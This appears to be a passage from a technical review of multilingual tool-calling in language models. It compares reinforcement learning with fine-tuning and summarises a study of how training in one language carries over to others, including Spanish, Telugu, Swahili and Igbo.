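The model seems to have partly learned a rule to write values in the user's language, not just a set of Spanish words. Reinforcement learning raised the Spanish score by about 24 points and the average for the other three languages by 12, so about half of the improvement carried over. The Dutch score hardly changed, perhaps because Dutch is less similar to Spanish or because its score started higher. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning transfers better than fine-tuning, but the two methods have equal averages, and reinforcement learning is clearly better only in Dutch.

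Reinforcement learning had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version that was best at Spanish tool calls solved 62% of a set of English mathematics problems, down from 71% before training. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 70%.

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, tested transfer more widely. They translated an English set of tool-calling tasks and trained five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on different combinations of up to ten languages. The training data had the same 3,174 examples in each language, and the test used different tools from those in training.

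Adding a second language to English training data raised tool-calling accuracy in that language by a median of 9.3 points. Accuracy also rose by 3.4 points in other non-English languages, including Telugu, which was never in the training data, and by 0.9 points in English. The second language doubled the number of examples, but the tasks were the same and training could already repeat the data up to six times, so more training alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

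Part of the transfer may come from learning which language to use for argument values. English examples can't teach a model whether values should follow the user's language or always be in English, because both rules give the same result when the user writes in English. Examples in any other language show which rule is right. Dhaliwal and colleagues translated values where appropriate and scored them by exact match, so a model that learned the rule from Spanish examples would also score higher in Telugu. Transfer may also come from a more general skill in choosing tools, which would fit Wu and colleagues' evidence that models represent tools similarly across several languages.

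Training on many languages can sometimes replace training on the one a developer needs. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained the two largest models in their study either on nine languages that excluded the tested one or on English plus the tested language. In Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language training did at least as well in all eight comparisons, half of which tested mathematics instead of tool calls. In Bengali and Swahili, it did about as well in five of eight comparisons and worse in the other three. The smallest model got slightly worse at tool calls once its training included more than four or five languages.

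In a regression over all the results, including mathematics, having the tested language in the training data adds an estimated 8.9 points, while going from one training language to ten adds only about 3.6 (0.053 × (1 − √0.1) ≈ 0.036). A developer who needs Swahili should therefore include Swahili examples, even machine-translated ones.

Training on other languages may help less with Igbo. Igbo requests fail mostly because models misread them, and a rule about which language to write arguments in doesn't help with that. None of these training experiments included Igbo.
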